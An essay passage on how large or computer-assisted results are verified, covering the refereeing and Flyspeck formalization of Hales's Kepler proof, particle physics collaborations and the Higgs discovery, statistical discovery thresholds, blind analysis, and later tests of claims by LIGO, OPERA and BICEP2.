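Another proof had appeared in print much faster but persuaded almost nobody. Wu-Yi Hsiang, a professor at Berkeley, announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture around 1990, and the *International Journal of Mathematics* published it in 1993. It was almost 100 pages long and extended Fejes Tóth's strategy. In 1994 Hales published explicit counterexamples to claims in the paper. Hsiang wrote a reply and continued to defend the proof.

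Hales was competing with Hsiang, so his opinion alone might not have settled the matter, but other specialists agreed with him. Gábor Fejes Tóth wrote in a review that "the greater part of the work has yet to be done". John Conway and Neil Sloane, two leading experts on sphere packing, found serious flaws, and Károly Bezdek came to a similar conclusion after studying the work at length. Doug Muder, who had proved the 77.31% limit, wrote that the community had reached a consensus and "no one buys it".

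As with Mochizuki's proof, experts could name the steps that failed, and publication did not outweigh their objections. The referees of Hales's proof found no step that failed, but there were too many steps for them to check.

### The journal's new policy

MacPherson told a meeting at the Royal Society in 2004 that the *Annals* editors had hoped to build confidence in computer-assisted proofs by verifying this one completely. "We failed," he said. The refereeing led the journal to a new general approach, which Thomas describes as closer to the way scientists treat experiments. Referees would look for high standards and consistency, and the journal would welcome new proofs of the same theorems by other methods.

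The statement is still on the journal's *Editorial Board* page. The editors will consider computer-assisted proofs of "exceptionally important" theorems. Referees use the traditional process to check the human part, which reduces the problem to one a computer can handle. They may not check the computer part line by line, but they examine how the authors have guarded against mistakes. The journal suggests interval arithmetic to guard against rounding errors, surveyable code and consistency checks for programming errors, and repeated calculations for machine errors. It calls code surveyable if an interested person can readily check that the code is "essentially operating as claimed". This is much weaker than Tymoczko's requirement that a mathematician be able to survey the whole proof. The sentence about line-by-line checking has not changed since the journal first issued the policy. The journal's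 newer *Submission Guidelines* require authors to declare any use of AI and to take full responsibility for the correctness of what they submit.

Hales's own programs met only some of these standards. They used interval arithmetic, and he and Ferguson had written separate versions of the code for the inequalities and compared the results. But the code was hard to review. Hales and Ferguson had run thousands of calculations over four years, and some were difficult to find in the published files without their help. They had also optimised the programs heavily, often without comments explaining how.

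### Flyspeck

In January 2003, while the paper was still awaiting publication, Hales announced a project to prove the conjecture formally. He called it Flyspeck, from the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". Hales writes in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024) that the project grew out of his frustration and was meant to bypass the referees, though he also expected formal proofs to become important in mathematics. He estimated at the outset that it would take 20 years of one person's work, which proved about right. The official account has 22 authors, and the main groups were in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi.

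Hales expected to formalize the 1998 proof, but as he spelled out more of its details, the text grew to nearly 600 pages and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 the French mathematician Christian Marchal found a better way to divide up space, which required more computer calculation but made the written argument much shorter. Hales rebuilt the proof around it and borrowed the hypermaps that Gonthier had used for the four-colour theorem.

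The new version has a simpler test for the arrangement around a ball. Each ball whose centre lies between 2 and 2.52 from that of the central ball gets a weight, which falls linearly from 1 at a distance of 2, where the balls touch, to 0 at 2.52. The claim is that the weights never total more than 12. The rest of the proof assumes that some arrangement exceeds 12 and eliminates the possible graphs, much as before.

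The team divided the work between two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle.

| Part of the proof | Proof assistant | Size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written argument | HOL Light | about 300 pages | about 5 hours |
| List of tame graphs | Isabelle | 18,762 graphs | a few hours |
| Linear programs | HOL Light | 43,078 programs | about 15 hours |
| Inequalities | HOL Light | over 23,000 after splitting | about 5,000 processor-hours |

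The inequalities took so long because HOL Light did not use the computer's ordinary arithmetic. Its kernel had to derive every addition and multiplication as a theorem. Alexey Solovyev, a doctoral student of Hales's, made this feasible by having the kernel prove large multiplication tables, so that it could look up products instead of deriving them each time. Ordinary software worked out in advance how to split each range, and the kernel then checked that the split worked. The calculations ran on Microsoft's cloud computers in July and August 2014, and the team finished that August. The proof has about half a million lines of code.

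### The mistakes it found

The most serious mistake was in the written argument, which the *Annals* believed its referees had checked successfully. One step of the original proof involves sliding groups of balls around the central ball until the regions between them have simple outlines. Hales and Ferguson had overlooked the possibility that a sliding ball might hit another one first. Hales found the gap while preparing the text for formalization, and the 2009 revision takes about 13 pages to show that such a collision cannot happen. It also lists many smaller corrections, including a misplaced decimal point and two constants whose definitions had been accidentally dropped.

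The Java program that the referees had barely read also contained a bug, in a shortcut that used the symmetry of the graphs. By luck, the original calculation never ran the faulty code, so the bug did not affect its results. But in an early draft of the new proof, the bug caused the program to miss two graphs, and any missing graph could represent a counterexample. The original list also included duplicates and graphs that were not tame, but these were harmless because eliminating them only took extra time.

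The team corrected hundreds of small errors. Because the team had formalized a new proof with new inequalities, the official account does not claim that the original was free of error. Flyspeck established that the theorem is true and showed that the referees were right to withhold their certificate, even though none of the errors was fatal.

### What remains to be trusted

People still have to check the formal statement, but it is short. A packing is a set V of points, the centres of the balls, with no two less than 2 apart. The theorem is that for every packing there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, V has at most πr³/√18 + cr² points within distance r of the origin.

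The statement does not mention density, but a bound on density follows in a few lines. A ball of radius 1 has a volume of 4π/3, and a container of radius r has a volume of 4πr³/3. If the container holds the centres of N balls, the balls fill N/r³ of its volume, apart from those that stick out at the edge. By the theorem, this share is at most π/√18 + c/r, which approaches π/√18 as the container grows. The team also proved basic facts about the definitions, for instance that the number called pi in the code is the limit of a familiar series.

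Hales considers the connection between the two proof assistants the weakest link. Isabelle proved that the list of graphs is complete. The team translated that statement by hand into HOL Light, which accepts it as an assumption. A mistake in the translation could leave a gap that neither program would detect. According to the official account, the translation involves no mathematical reasoning, and both programs read the list of graphs from the same file. In 2018 several members of the team began working towards proving the statement in HOL Light itself. Solovyev estimated that the check would take about 3,000 hours of computing, but the statement was still an assumption when Hales wrote his retrospective.

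Other people repeated the rest of the verification. Josef Urban, one of the official account's authors, and an anonymous referee each reran all the parts, and Mark Adams replayed the main argument in HOL Zero, a separate proof assistant designed to be especially trustworthy. According to Adams, an auditor of such a project should look for unapproved axioms and misleading definitions or displays, and assume that someone may have cheated on purpose.

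When the project was finished, Hales told New Scientist that the referees' opinion about the correctness of the proof "no longer matters". The philosophy blog M-Phi discussed the remark in *Is the human referee becoming expendable in mathematics?* (2014). The more careful official account says that people still have to oversee the process, but that only a small part of the oversight needs specialised mathematical knowledge and any trained user of the two programs can do the rest. The journal *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* published the account in 2017, after peer review.

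Before Flyspeck, mathematicians who relied on the theorem trusted the panel's partial check, the agreement between Hales's and Ferguson's programs, and the fact that nobody had found an error that could not be fixed. They also had little reason to suspect that the conjecture was false, since most had believed it long before there was a proof. Now they can rely on a small kernel, repeated runs, a few definitions and one translation by hand. Flyspeck did not help those who wanted to understand the result. In 2003 the mathematician Pierre Deligne had said of computer-aided proofs, "I believe in a proof if I understand it." Flyspeck relied on computers even more heavily than the 1998 proof had.

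## Particle physics collaborations and the Higgs discovery, 1983 to 2012

No physicist could check the discovery of the Higgs boson alone, even with the patience that would in principle have let one mathematician read all of Hales's argument and code. The evidence came from detectors that thousands of people built and ran, and the published articles only summarise it.

Two collaborations, ATLAS and CMS, announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in July 2012. A collaboration is a group that builds an experiment and publishes its results under a common author list, and ATLAS and CMS each have more than 3,000 physicists. Their detectors are at different points on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, where beams of protons travel in opposite directions and collide.

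### From a collision to a result

*Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (Junk and Lyons, 2020) describes how several groups of specialists share the work of turning collisions into a published number. The ATLAS detector surrounds the beams with layers of instruments and has about 100 million electronic channels. The inner layers record the tracks of charged particles. The next layers stop most particles and measure their energy, and the outermost layers detect muons, heavier relatives of the electron that pass through the other layers.

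Protons collide inside the detector about a billion times a second, but the computers can record at most about a thousand of these events per second. A system called the trigger chooses which ones to keep. At CMS, its first stage has less than four microseconds for each decision. The other events are permanently lost, so specialists have to estimate how many interesting ones the trigger misses.

Programs turn the detector's electronic signals into tracks and energies. Calibration groups check these against known particles such as the Z boson, whose mass earlier experiments measured precisely. If its mass comes out slightly wrong, they correct the energy scale. Theorists calculate how often known processes should occur, and programs simulate collisions and follow the particles through a model of the detector. Analysts compare the real data with these predictions, and experts in statistics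 help them interpret any differences.

Any of these steps can introduce systematic uncertainty, meaning possible error from the apparatus or the analysis. Random fluctuations average out over many events, but an energy scale that is 1% too high makes every measured energy 1% too high, however much data there is. Physicists estimate such errors and report them separately from random errors. Junk and Lyons think the worst ones are those that people overlook or wrongly dismiss. Someone in one group is unlikely to notice such an error in another group's work, because a calibration expert may not understand the theory and a theorist may not know which parts of the detector were broken when the data were taken.

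### The W and Z bosons and the top quark

In 1983 the UA1 and UA2 collaborations at CERN discovered the W and Z bosons, the particles that carry the weak nuclear force. That year, physicists at Stanford submitted the 99-author article that Hardwig used as his example. Ten years later CDF, a collaboration at Fermilab near Chicago, had about 500 members, according to Physics World.

CDF was searching for the top quark, the last of the six quarks that theory predicted. A top quark decays almost at once, and other processes can leave the same remains. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Evidence for the Top Quark* explains, the physicists never found a particle that only a top quark could have produced. They argued that certain decay products appeared more often than they would have without it. This kind of argument depends on a good estimate of the other processes, and there was reason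 to be careful. In the 1980s UA1 had published a signal for a top quark with a mass of 40 GeV and soon retracted it, as a history on Science 2.0 recalls. (Particle physicists measure mass in GeV. A proton has a mass of about 1 GeV and a gold atom about 180.)

By late 1993 CDF had a top quark signal that was too strong to ignore but too weak to call a discovery, so it put the word "evidence" in the title of its article. The article had more than 400 authors by Fourmilab's count and ran to 61 pages in print. Physics Today's *Fermilab Tevatron Collider Group Goes Over the Top—Cautiously* (1994) reported that other physicists were cautiously enthusiastic, although most had not yet seen the 153-page preprint.

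In *The Evidence for the Top Quark*, the philosopher Kent Staley (2004) examined how CDF reached this claim and whether bias had affected it. Some members worried that analysts had chosen the rules for selecting events after seeing which events would pass. That would make the signal look stronger than it was, even if everyone acted in good faith.

A second Fermilab collaboration, DØ, was working about a mile away. Members of the two groups ate in the same cafeteria and took care not to reveal anything, according to Science 2.0's *Top Secret*. The groups agreed that either could hand the laboratory's director a discovery paper, which would give the other a week to finish its own. CDF did so on 17 February 1995, and both submitted their papers a week later. CDF's *Observation of Top Quark Production in Pbar-P Collisions* gave a top quark mass of 176 GeV, and DØ's *Observation of the Top Quark*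 gave 199 GeV. The two values agreed within their uncertainties, which were more than 10 GeV for CDF and about 30 GeV for DØ.

### How a collaboration approves a result

Members of a collaboration review one another's results before outsiders see them. Junk and Lyons describe the procedure at CDF, which they consider typical. The analysts present their result to a working group of colleagues who study similar questions, and they write a note that explains the analysis to physicists outside the collaboration. The group's questions may require a lot of further work. The analysts present the result again at a later meeting, where they must answer every question to the group's satisfaction. They can then show the result at conferences, with every figure labelled "Preliminary".

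A draft journal article first goes for review to a committee of members who know the subject but did not work on the analysis. It then goes to the whole collaboration, and again after corrections. LHC collaborations publish too many papers for everyone to read them all, so each member institution has to read and comment on a certain number. The rounds continue until the collaboration reaches consensus, which can take months or years. Everyone on the author list then signs, in alphabetical order. Members who still disagree can remove their names, and Junk and Lyons note that many missing names would be a strong warning to readers.

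A journal sends the paper to referees only after this. The referees often belong to a rival collaboration, and they sometimes find problems that thousands of authors missed. Junk and Lyons suggest that a collaboration can convince itself by repeating the same arguments.

The division of labour also provides some protection, because each calibration group supplies the same corrections to every analysis, and analysts who hope for a particular result cannot adjust the calibration to get it. A committee of statistics experts advises on the calculations. The mathematicians who classified the finite simple groups had no such central teams. But reviewers in a collaboration mostly question the people who did the work and do not repeat it from the raw data. Calibration and reconstruction take so much work that a collaboration usually does them only once, and a mistake there would affect every analysis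 that uses them.

*Image and Logic* (1997), the historian Peter Galison's study of physicists at work, helps to explain how people who do not understand one another's jobs can produce a result together. Galison argued that theorists, experimenters and instrument builders have separate traditions and cooperate in what he called trading zones. Like peoples who trade without sharing a language, they develop a simplified way of communicating that is good enough for the exchange. A calibration group, for instance, can give analysts a correction and its uncertainty without teaching them electronics.

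The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina compared CERN experiments with molecular biology laboratories in *Epistemic Cultures* (1999). Work and credit in the biology laboratories still belonged largely to individuals, while the physics experiments used constant meetings and reports to spread information through the group. She thought the physics collaboration, rather than any individual, had become the knower. Her view is close to Hardwig's suggestion that a community can know something that none of its members knows.

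### Five sigma and the look-elsewhere effect

A collaboration also needs a rule for when an excess of events counts as a discovery. In *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, Lyons (2013) gives an example in which known processes should produce one event on average, but the experiment records ten. The probability of ten or more events by chance is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. Physicists convert this probability into sigma, the number of standard deviations above the mean of a bell curve at which a value that high or higher is equally unlikely. Here it is 5.2 sigma. By convention, three sigma, a chance of about 1 in 740, counts as "evidence", and five sigma, about 1 in 3.5 million, counts as a discovery.

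These are the chances of getting such data if there is no new particle. *Higgs in a box* (2022) points out that they are not the chance that there is no new particle. Junk and Lyons illustrate the difference with an example from Lyons's granddaughter. About half of all murderers may eat toast for breakfast, but very few people who eat toast are murderers.

The calculation changes when physicists look in many places. Suppose a search covers 100 separate mass ranges, each with a 0.1% chance of producing a bump of 3.1 sigma or more by luck. The chance of at least one such bump is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. Physicists call the 0.1% the local probability and the 9.5% the global probability. Because of this look-elsewhere effect, a local significance of 3.1 sigma corresponds to a global significance of only about 1.3 sigma.

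Theory did not predict the mass of the Higgs boson, so ATLAS searched from 110 to 600 GeV. The probability that background alone would produce an excess at least as strong as the one observed was 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ at that particular mass (the local probability, 5.9 sigma) and 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ anywhere in the range (the global probability, 5.1 sigma). Searching the whole range made such a chance excess about 100 times more likely.

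Calculating so small a global probability directly would take many millions of simulated experiments. Gross and Vitells (2010) offered a shortcut in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*. Physicists simulate experiments without a new particle and plot the strength of the signal, measured as the square of the number of sigma, at each possible mass. They then count how often the curve rises past a low level such as 0.5. About 100 simulations give a good average, according to *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026).

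Raising the level from 0.5 to c divides the expected number of crossings by e^((c − 0.5)/2). At 5.9 sigma, c is 34.8, so the divisor is about 28 million. If the curve crossed the low level an average of five times per simulation, the chance that it would reach 5.9 sigma anywhere would be about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, close to the ATLAS figure.

*The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) traces the five-sigma rule to a rough allowance for this effect, quoting older advice to theorists to "wait for nearly 5σ effects". Lyons gives other reasons for a high threshold, including that many effects of three or four sigma have disappeared when more data came in, though he thought it worth checking whether five-sigma claims really hold up better than four-sigma ones.

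Systematic uncertainties are also hard to estimate. If they dominate a five-sigma result and are twice as large as the physicists estimated, the correct figure is 2.5 sigma, which means background alone would produce a signal at least that strong about 1 time in 160. Junk and Lyons add that rival collaborations need to agree on a threshold in advance, since otherwise the credit would go to whoever had the lowest standards. They also acknowledge that no threshold helps if a large systematic error goes unnoticed, because it can produce a false signal of any strength.

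Lyons nevertheless argued against using a single threshold for every search, because these reasons apply to some searches far more than to others. He suggested three sigma for single top quark production, which theory predicted and for which the quark's mass was already known. He suggested seven for supersymmetric particles, which are hypothetical partners of the known particles and could appear in many forms, and more than eight for neutrinos that travel faster than light. His figure for the Higgs boson was five.

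His other objection is that a fixed threshold does not depend on the amount of data. In his example with ten events, suppose that ten is exactly the number expected if a new particle exists. If the experiment ran ten times as long, the expected number would be 10 without the particle and 100 with it. A count of 31 would again be an excess of slightly over five sigma, but it would be about 100 million times more likely without the particle than with it. Physicists would then have good reason to check their estimate of the known processes rather than announce the particle.

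Lyons proposed instead that collaborations report the local and global probabilities and let readers judge, so that little would depend on whether a result reached 4.9 or 5.0 sigma. He doubted that his colleagues would give up a yes-or-no rule. They had not always applied it strictly; CDF announced the top quark at 4.8 sigma.

### Blind analysis

A number of sigma is misleading if the result influenced the analysts' choices. In 1981 a group at Stanford reported possible signs of free quarks, although quarks normally exist only inside other particles. The group levitated small niobium spheres and measured their electric charge, and 14 of 39 measurements gave the fractional charges expected from quarks. The physicists could see the resulting charge while deciding which runs to accept and which corrections to apply.

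The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested that the computer add a secret random number to each charge and remove it only after the group had made all its decisions. The group published no further results on free quarks. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) calls the random-number method the first use of blind analysis in particle physics.

In a search for a new particle, analysts usually hide the events in the region where the signal would appear. They develop their method on simulated collisions and on control samples, which are real data with little or no signal. Once the method is final, they "open the box" by looking at the hidden events, and accept whatever they find. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* allows later changes only if it would look stupid not to make them, as when every dark matter candidate appeared at midnight between the first Saturday and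 Sunday of a month. At BABAR, a collaboration in California, internal reviewers approved results before anyone opened the box, so their approval could not depend on whether they liked the answer, according to *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*.

Repeated experiments can agree and still be wrong if they share a weakness. Junk and Lyons describe a case from 2003, when four experiments reported a particle made of five quarks, the Θ⁺, at between four and five sigma. Six more experiments supported it over the next couple of years. Other studies, many with much more data, found nothing, including one that repeated an original experiment with the same reaction and beam energy. Junk and Lyons list choices made without blinding, poor estimates of the background and bad luck among the likely causes of the positive results.

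Blinding makes an analysis take longer, and it does not suit exploration, because physicists cannot hide a region of the data before they know where to look. *Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* notes that BABAR found one unexpected particle without it. In *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics*, Chekanov (2021) argued that physicists use blinding inconsistently, and that it cannot work in its traditional form when there is so much data that the main uncertainty is how well they understand the known processes.

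### The Higgs results of July 2012

The Higgs boson is a particle associated with the field that gives other elementary particles their mass. It decays almost immediately, so ATLAS and CMS searched for several sets of decay products, called channels. In the two-photon channel, they calculated the mass of the particle that would have produced each pair of photons. Known processes give a smooth curve of masses, and a new particle adds a narrow bump. The channel with two Z bosons, which decay into four electrons or muons, has far fewer events but also far less background. In a window around 125 GeV, CMS expected 3.8 events from known processes and saw nine. The channel with two W bosons gives only a rough mass, because neutrinos carry some of the energy out of the detector.

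| | ATLAS | CMS |
|---|---|---|
| Mass (GeV), with statistical and systematic uncertainties | 126.0 ± 0.4 ± 0.4 | 125.3 ± 0.4 ± 0.5 |
| Two photons | 4.5 sigma | 4.1 sigma |
| Two Z bosons | 3.6 sigma | 3.2 sigma |
| Two W bosons | 2.8 sigma | 1.6 sigma |
| All channels, local | 5.9 sigma | 5.0 sigma |
| All channels, global | 5.1 sigma (110–600 GeV) | 4.5 sigma (110–145 GeV) |

These figures come from the ATLAS Collaboration's *Observation of a New Particle* (2012) and the CMS Collaboration's *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV* (2012). The CMS result was below five sigma globally, so it met the discovery rule only if the rule applies to the local figure. The expected local significance for a Higgs boson was 4.9 sigma at ATLAS and 5.8 at CMS. The ATLAS result was stronger than expected and the CMS result weaker, which random fluctuations could explain.

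Both collaborations fixed their methods for the 2012 data before looking at the results. CMS required formal approval first, and ATLAS hid the relevant masses in the W channel until its predictions matched the control samples. They could not be fully blind to the 2011 data, because they had already published an excess near 125 GeV. The 2012 data were therefore the cleaner test, and on their own gave 4.9 sigma at ATLAS and 3.8 at CMS. Because the earlier data had already pointed to a narrow range of masses, these figures need only a small correction for searching at many masses.

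The ATLAS and CMS measurements of the Higgs mass differ by 0.7 GeV, which is within their uncertainties. The agreement is strong evidence because the two collaborations did much of their work separately. Different people recorded different collisions with detectors built on different principles. To measure photon energy, CMS used lead tungstate crystals and ATLAS used liquid argon. Each collaboration also wrote its own reconstruction software and chose its own rules for selecting events.

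ATLAS and CMS relied on the same accelerator and took the expected rates of Higgs production from the same handbook. Both generated collisions with programs such as POWHEG and PYTHIA and used Geant to simulate the detector. They had developed their statistical method together, and both used the Z boson to calibrate energies. An error in the theory or simulation could have affected both in the same way, but it would have been unlikely to create the main signal. In the two-photon channel, the collaborations estimated the background by fitting a smooth curve to the real data, so the excess of events they found did not depend on a simulation of known processes. An error in the theory would more easily have misled them about whether the particle behaved like a Higgs boson. They were cautious about this, announcing a new particle compatible with the Higgs boson of the standard theory and asking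 for more data.

### Who can answer for the paper

None of the ATLAS article's authors could defend its result in full. In 2014 the philosophers Eric Winsberg, Bryce Huebner and Rebecca Kukla argued that this creates a problem of accountability. They asked who can explain and justify the choices that went into the result, whereas Hardwig had asked whether people can know something when others hold the evidence.

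Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla concluded that no author of a large collaboration's paper can justify the balance its result strikes between the risk of a false claim and the risk of missing a real effect, and they doubted that the group could do so either. A physicist who has to put a number on a poorly understood uncertainty affects that balance, because a larger number makes a false claim less likely but a real effect easier to miss. The data do not settle which mistake is worse, so the choice depends partly on what the physicist cares about. In a large collaboration many people make such choices separately, and nobody keeps track of all their reasons.

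Junk and Lyons give an example of how this can go wrong even when everyone is careful. Physicists in a hurry for a preliminary result deliberately overestimate their systematic uncertainties. If others later combine that result with more measurements, their calculation may overstate how strongly it depends on some quantity, such as an energy scale. The result then seems to determine that quantity very precisely, and the uncertainty on the combined measurement can be too small.

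One reply is that shared standards remove much of the need to know each colleague's reasons. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt argued in 2013 that scientists can rely on one another partly because they follow common conventions about acceptable risks of error. The five-sigma rule is such a convention, and common calibrations work similarly. This reply is weakest for systematic uncertainties, where conventions leave the most room for judgement. Junk and Lyons say that these uncertainties often raise the hardest questions for the statistics committees.

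Another reply is that the collaboration can be accountable even if no member is. It can pass any question to the person who knows the answer, and its reviewers have already asked many such questions. By signing, an author then expresses trust in the procedure and no longer vouches for every step. This works as long as the experts are available or have left good records, much as the proof of the classification depended on people who remembered unpublished arguments. Junk and Lyons describe a CERN project to preserve data, software and documentation for this purpose, which was still being tested when they wrote.

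CMS provided a check on ATLAS that did not depend on anyone's memory. It made its own judgement calls and found a particle at almost the same mass. Two separate sets of undocumented choices are very unlikely to produce the same false bump. But where both collaborations took a number from the same handbook or program, they relied on the same judgement calls, so comparing their results cannot reveal a mistake in that number.

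## Collaboration results put to the test, 2010 to 2026

ATLAS and CMS, two teams with different detectors, presented their evidence for the Higgs boson on the same day, so each result was a check on the other. Most large experiments have no such partner, and other physicists can take years to test their results. The claims below were prominent enough for somebody to test, so they can't be used to estimate how often collaborations are wrong. Among them, the number of sigma was a poor guide to which claims would last. The three claims at six or seven sigma all faced serious problems, while the discovery of gravitational waves, at 5.1 sigma, has held up.

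| Claim | Stated strength | What decided it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIGO and Virgo: a gravitational-wave candidate (2010) | one false alarm in 7,000 years | Organisers revealed that they had planted it | 6 months |
| LIGO: a collision of black holes (2016) | 5.1 sigma | Outside analyses and later events confirmed it | 18 months |
| OPERA: neutrinos faster than light (2011) | 6 sigma | A loose cable and a second detector showed it was wrong | 6 months |
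| BICEP2: gravitational waves from the early universe (2014) | up to 7 sigma | Satellite data showed that dust could explain much of the signal | 10 months |
| Event Horizon Telescope: a ring around a black hole (2019) | none given | Other analysts and new data supported it, with some dissent | 5 years |
| Brookhaven: the muon's magnetism differs from theory (2006) | about 3.5 sigma | A new experiment confirmed the measurement, but the prediction changed | 15 and 19 years |
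| CDF: a W boson heavier than theory allows (2022) | 7 sigma | Other experiments disagree, and nobody knows why | unresolved |

### The planted signal of 2010

Gravitational waves are ripples in space that massive objects produce as they circle each other and collide. LIGO looks for them with two detectors, one in Washington state and one in Louisiana, and works with Virgo, a third detector in Italy. Each detector uses a laser to compare the lengths of two arms several kilometres long. Ordinary disturbances easily hide or imitate a wave's tiny effect, so physicists look for the same pattern at two sites at nearly the same time.

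The collaborations tested themselves with blind injections. A few people sworn to secrecy could move the detectors' mirrors to imitate a passing gravitational wave. Everyone else knew this might happen, but not when.

On 16 September 2010 the search program found a strong candidate in both LIGO detectors. Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*, explain how the analysts estimated how often noise could produce a similar one. They shifted the record from one detector by more than the time a wave needs to travel between the sites, so any match that remained had to be an accident. The first 100 shifts showed only that such an accident would happen less than once in 23 years. The analysts then shifted four months of data by every multiple of five seconds, giving the equivalent of 200,000 years of observation.

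They found five accidental matches at least as strong as the candidate, a rate of one per 40,000 years. Because they had searched in six categories, the rate for the whole search was about one per 7,000 years. The chance of such an accident during the months they analysed was 7 × 10⁻⁵, or about 3.8 sigma.

All five accidents paired the candidate's own signal in Washington with a burst of noise in Louisiana. When the analysts left out the seconds around the candidate, no accident was as strong. They therefore had to decide whether to count the candidate as part of the noise. The sociologist Harry Collins, who spent years among the LIGO physicists, describes their argument over these "little dogs" in *Gravity's Ghost and Big Dog* (2013). The collaborations kept them in, which made the signal look weaker than it was if it was real. Leaving them out would have meant assuming that it was real.

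The physicists also searched for an ordinary cause. Seismometers, microphones and magnetometers had recorded nothing that could explain the signal. There was a loud burst of noise in Louisiana nine seconds earlier, but the signal was still there after the analysts removed it. The physicists drafted a paper and debated whether its title could claim more than "evidence". In March 2011 the organisers opened an envelope and revealed that they had inserted the signal themselves.

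The collaborations considered the test a success, but it also revealed mistakes by the people who ran it. According to *Parameter estimation for compact binary coalescence signals* (2013), the injected signal had the wrong sign in both LIGO detectors, so it did not match the one in Virgo, and a software bug had set part of the waveform to zero. The analysts had already run into puzzles while estimating the source's properties, and *Gravitational Waves* (2012), a review of the field, traces some of these to outdated injection software.

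An earlier injection had gone less well. It went into the data while the ground in Louisiana was unusually unsteady, and a rule for discarding noisy periods removed it from the main list of events. The analysts planned to examine the discarded periods separately, but *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports that the organisers revealed the details first. The exercise showed that a reasonable rule could hide a signal, but not whether the team would have recovered it.

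### The first detection

On 14 September 2015 both LIGO detectors recorded a much stronger signal, from two black holes that had merged more than a billion light-years away. Collins reports in *Gravity's Kiss* (2017) that many members assumed it was another injection until their leaders told them nobody had made one. The collaboration also investigated whether somebody could have planted a signal without permission.

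The signal was stronger than every accidental match in the equivalent of 608,000 years of data. After allowing for three categories of search, the analysts calculated that noise would produce such an event less than once in 203,000 years, a significance of at least 5.1 sigma. The collaborations announced the discovery in February 2016, after five months of checking, and released the data around the event.

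In 2017 physicists at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen used the public data to argue that the noise in LIGO's two detectors was correlated. This mattered because shifting the records gives the right rate of accidental matches only if the noise at the two sites is independent. Other physicists repeated the test with a waveform that fitted the signal better and found no significant correlation. A group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton wrote its own search software, recovered the 2015 event and found candidates that LIGO had not listed.

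These analyses could expose mistakes in LIGO's software but not a fault in its detectors, because they started from the same recordings. Stronger evidence came in August 2017, when LIGO and Virgo detected two neutron stars merging. A satellite recorded a burst of gamma rays less than two seconds later, and astronomers then found the fading light of the collision, neither of which a fault in LIGO could have produced.

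### Neutrinos faster than light

OPERA was a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy that recorded neutrinos sent from CERN, 730 kilometres away. Light would cover that distance in about 2.4 milliseconds. In September 2011 the collaboration reported that the neutrinos arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have, which would make them about 7.4 kilometres per second faster than light.

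The random uncertainty was 6.9 nanoseconds and the systematic uncertainty 7.4. Together they came to about 10, so the result was six sigma. With unlimited data, only the systematic uncertainty would have remained, and the result would have looked even stronger at 8.2 sigma, above the threshold of eight that Lyons suggested for such neutrinos.

There was good reason to doubt OPERA's result. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had reached Earth within hours of its light after travelling for about 168,000 years. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years early, although they had far less energy than CERN's neutrinos. Some OPERA members also declined to sign the paper, the kind of warning Junk and Lyons describe.

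The collaboration asked outsiders to look for a mistake and repeated the measurement. CERN had sent protons in long pulses, so nobody could tell which part of a pulse had produced a given neutrino. In the autumn it sent very short pulses instead. OPERA recorded 20 neutrinos and again found them about 60 nanoseconds early. This ruled out an error caused by the long pulses, but the repeat used the same clocks and cables.

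The cause was a fibre-optic cable, not fully plugged in, that carried the time signal to the underground clock. Less light came through, so the signal registered late, the clock ran behind, and the neutrinos seemed to arrive early. A smaller fault in the clock itself worked in the opposite direction. The collaboration made the problems public in February 2012. Physicists then studied muons that had passed through both OPERA and LVD, a neighbouring detector, and found that OPERA's timing had been shifted by about 73 nanoseconds from 2008 until the end of 2011. That was ten times the systematic uncertainty in the paper.

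In March 2012 Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, reported the speed of neutrinos from the same beam, measured with another detector under the same mountain. They detected only seven neutrinos, which travelled at the speed of light within the uncertainties. OPERA's spokesman and its physics coordinator resigned at the end of the month. The final version of OPERA's paper, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011), agrees with the ICARUS result. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, used a dedicated beam and a second timing system and also found no difference from the speed of light.

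### BICEP2 and the dust

BICEP2's data were right, unlike OPERA's, which were wrong because of a loose cable. BICEP2 was a telescope at the South Pole that measured the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe. According to some theories, the universe expanded enormously in its first instant, producing gravitational waves. These waves would have left a faint swirling pattern, called B-modes, in the polarization of the radiation.

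In March 2014 the collaboration announced that it had found B-modes on the expected scale, more than five sigma above what other known effects in the early universe would produce. It found a value of about 0.2 for r, which measures the strength of the gravitational waves. It excluded a value of zero at seven sigma, or 5.9 sigma after subtracting its best estimate of the B-modes produced by dust in our own galaxy.

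Dust grains also emit polarized radiation, and BICEP2 observed at a single frequency, 150 gigahertz, at which the two sources look alike. Observing at several frequencies can separate them, because dust becomes much brighter relative to the background as the frequency rises. The Planck satellite had measured polarization across the whole sky at up to 353 gigahertz, where dust dominates, but its team had not yet published the data for this region, so the BICEP2 team had to estimate the dust emission from models based on little data.

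Planck's measurements, published in September 2014, showed that dust could produce a signal about as strong as the one BICEP2 had reported. The two teams then combined their data in *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data* (2015) and found strong evidence of dust but no significant evidence of the gravitational waves. They could give only an upper limit for r, 0.12, rather than a value. *BICEP2 / Keck Array VI* (2015) lowered the limit to 0.07 by adding observations at 95 gigahertz.

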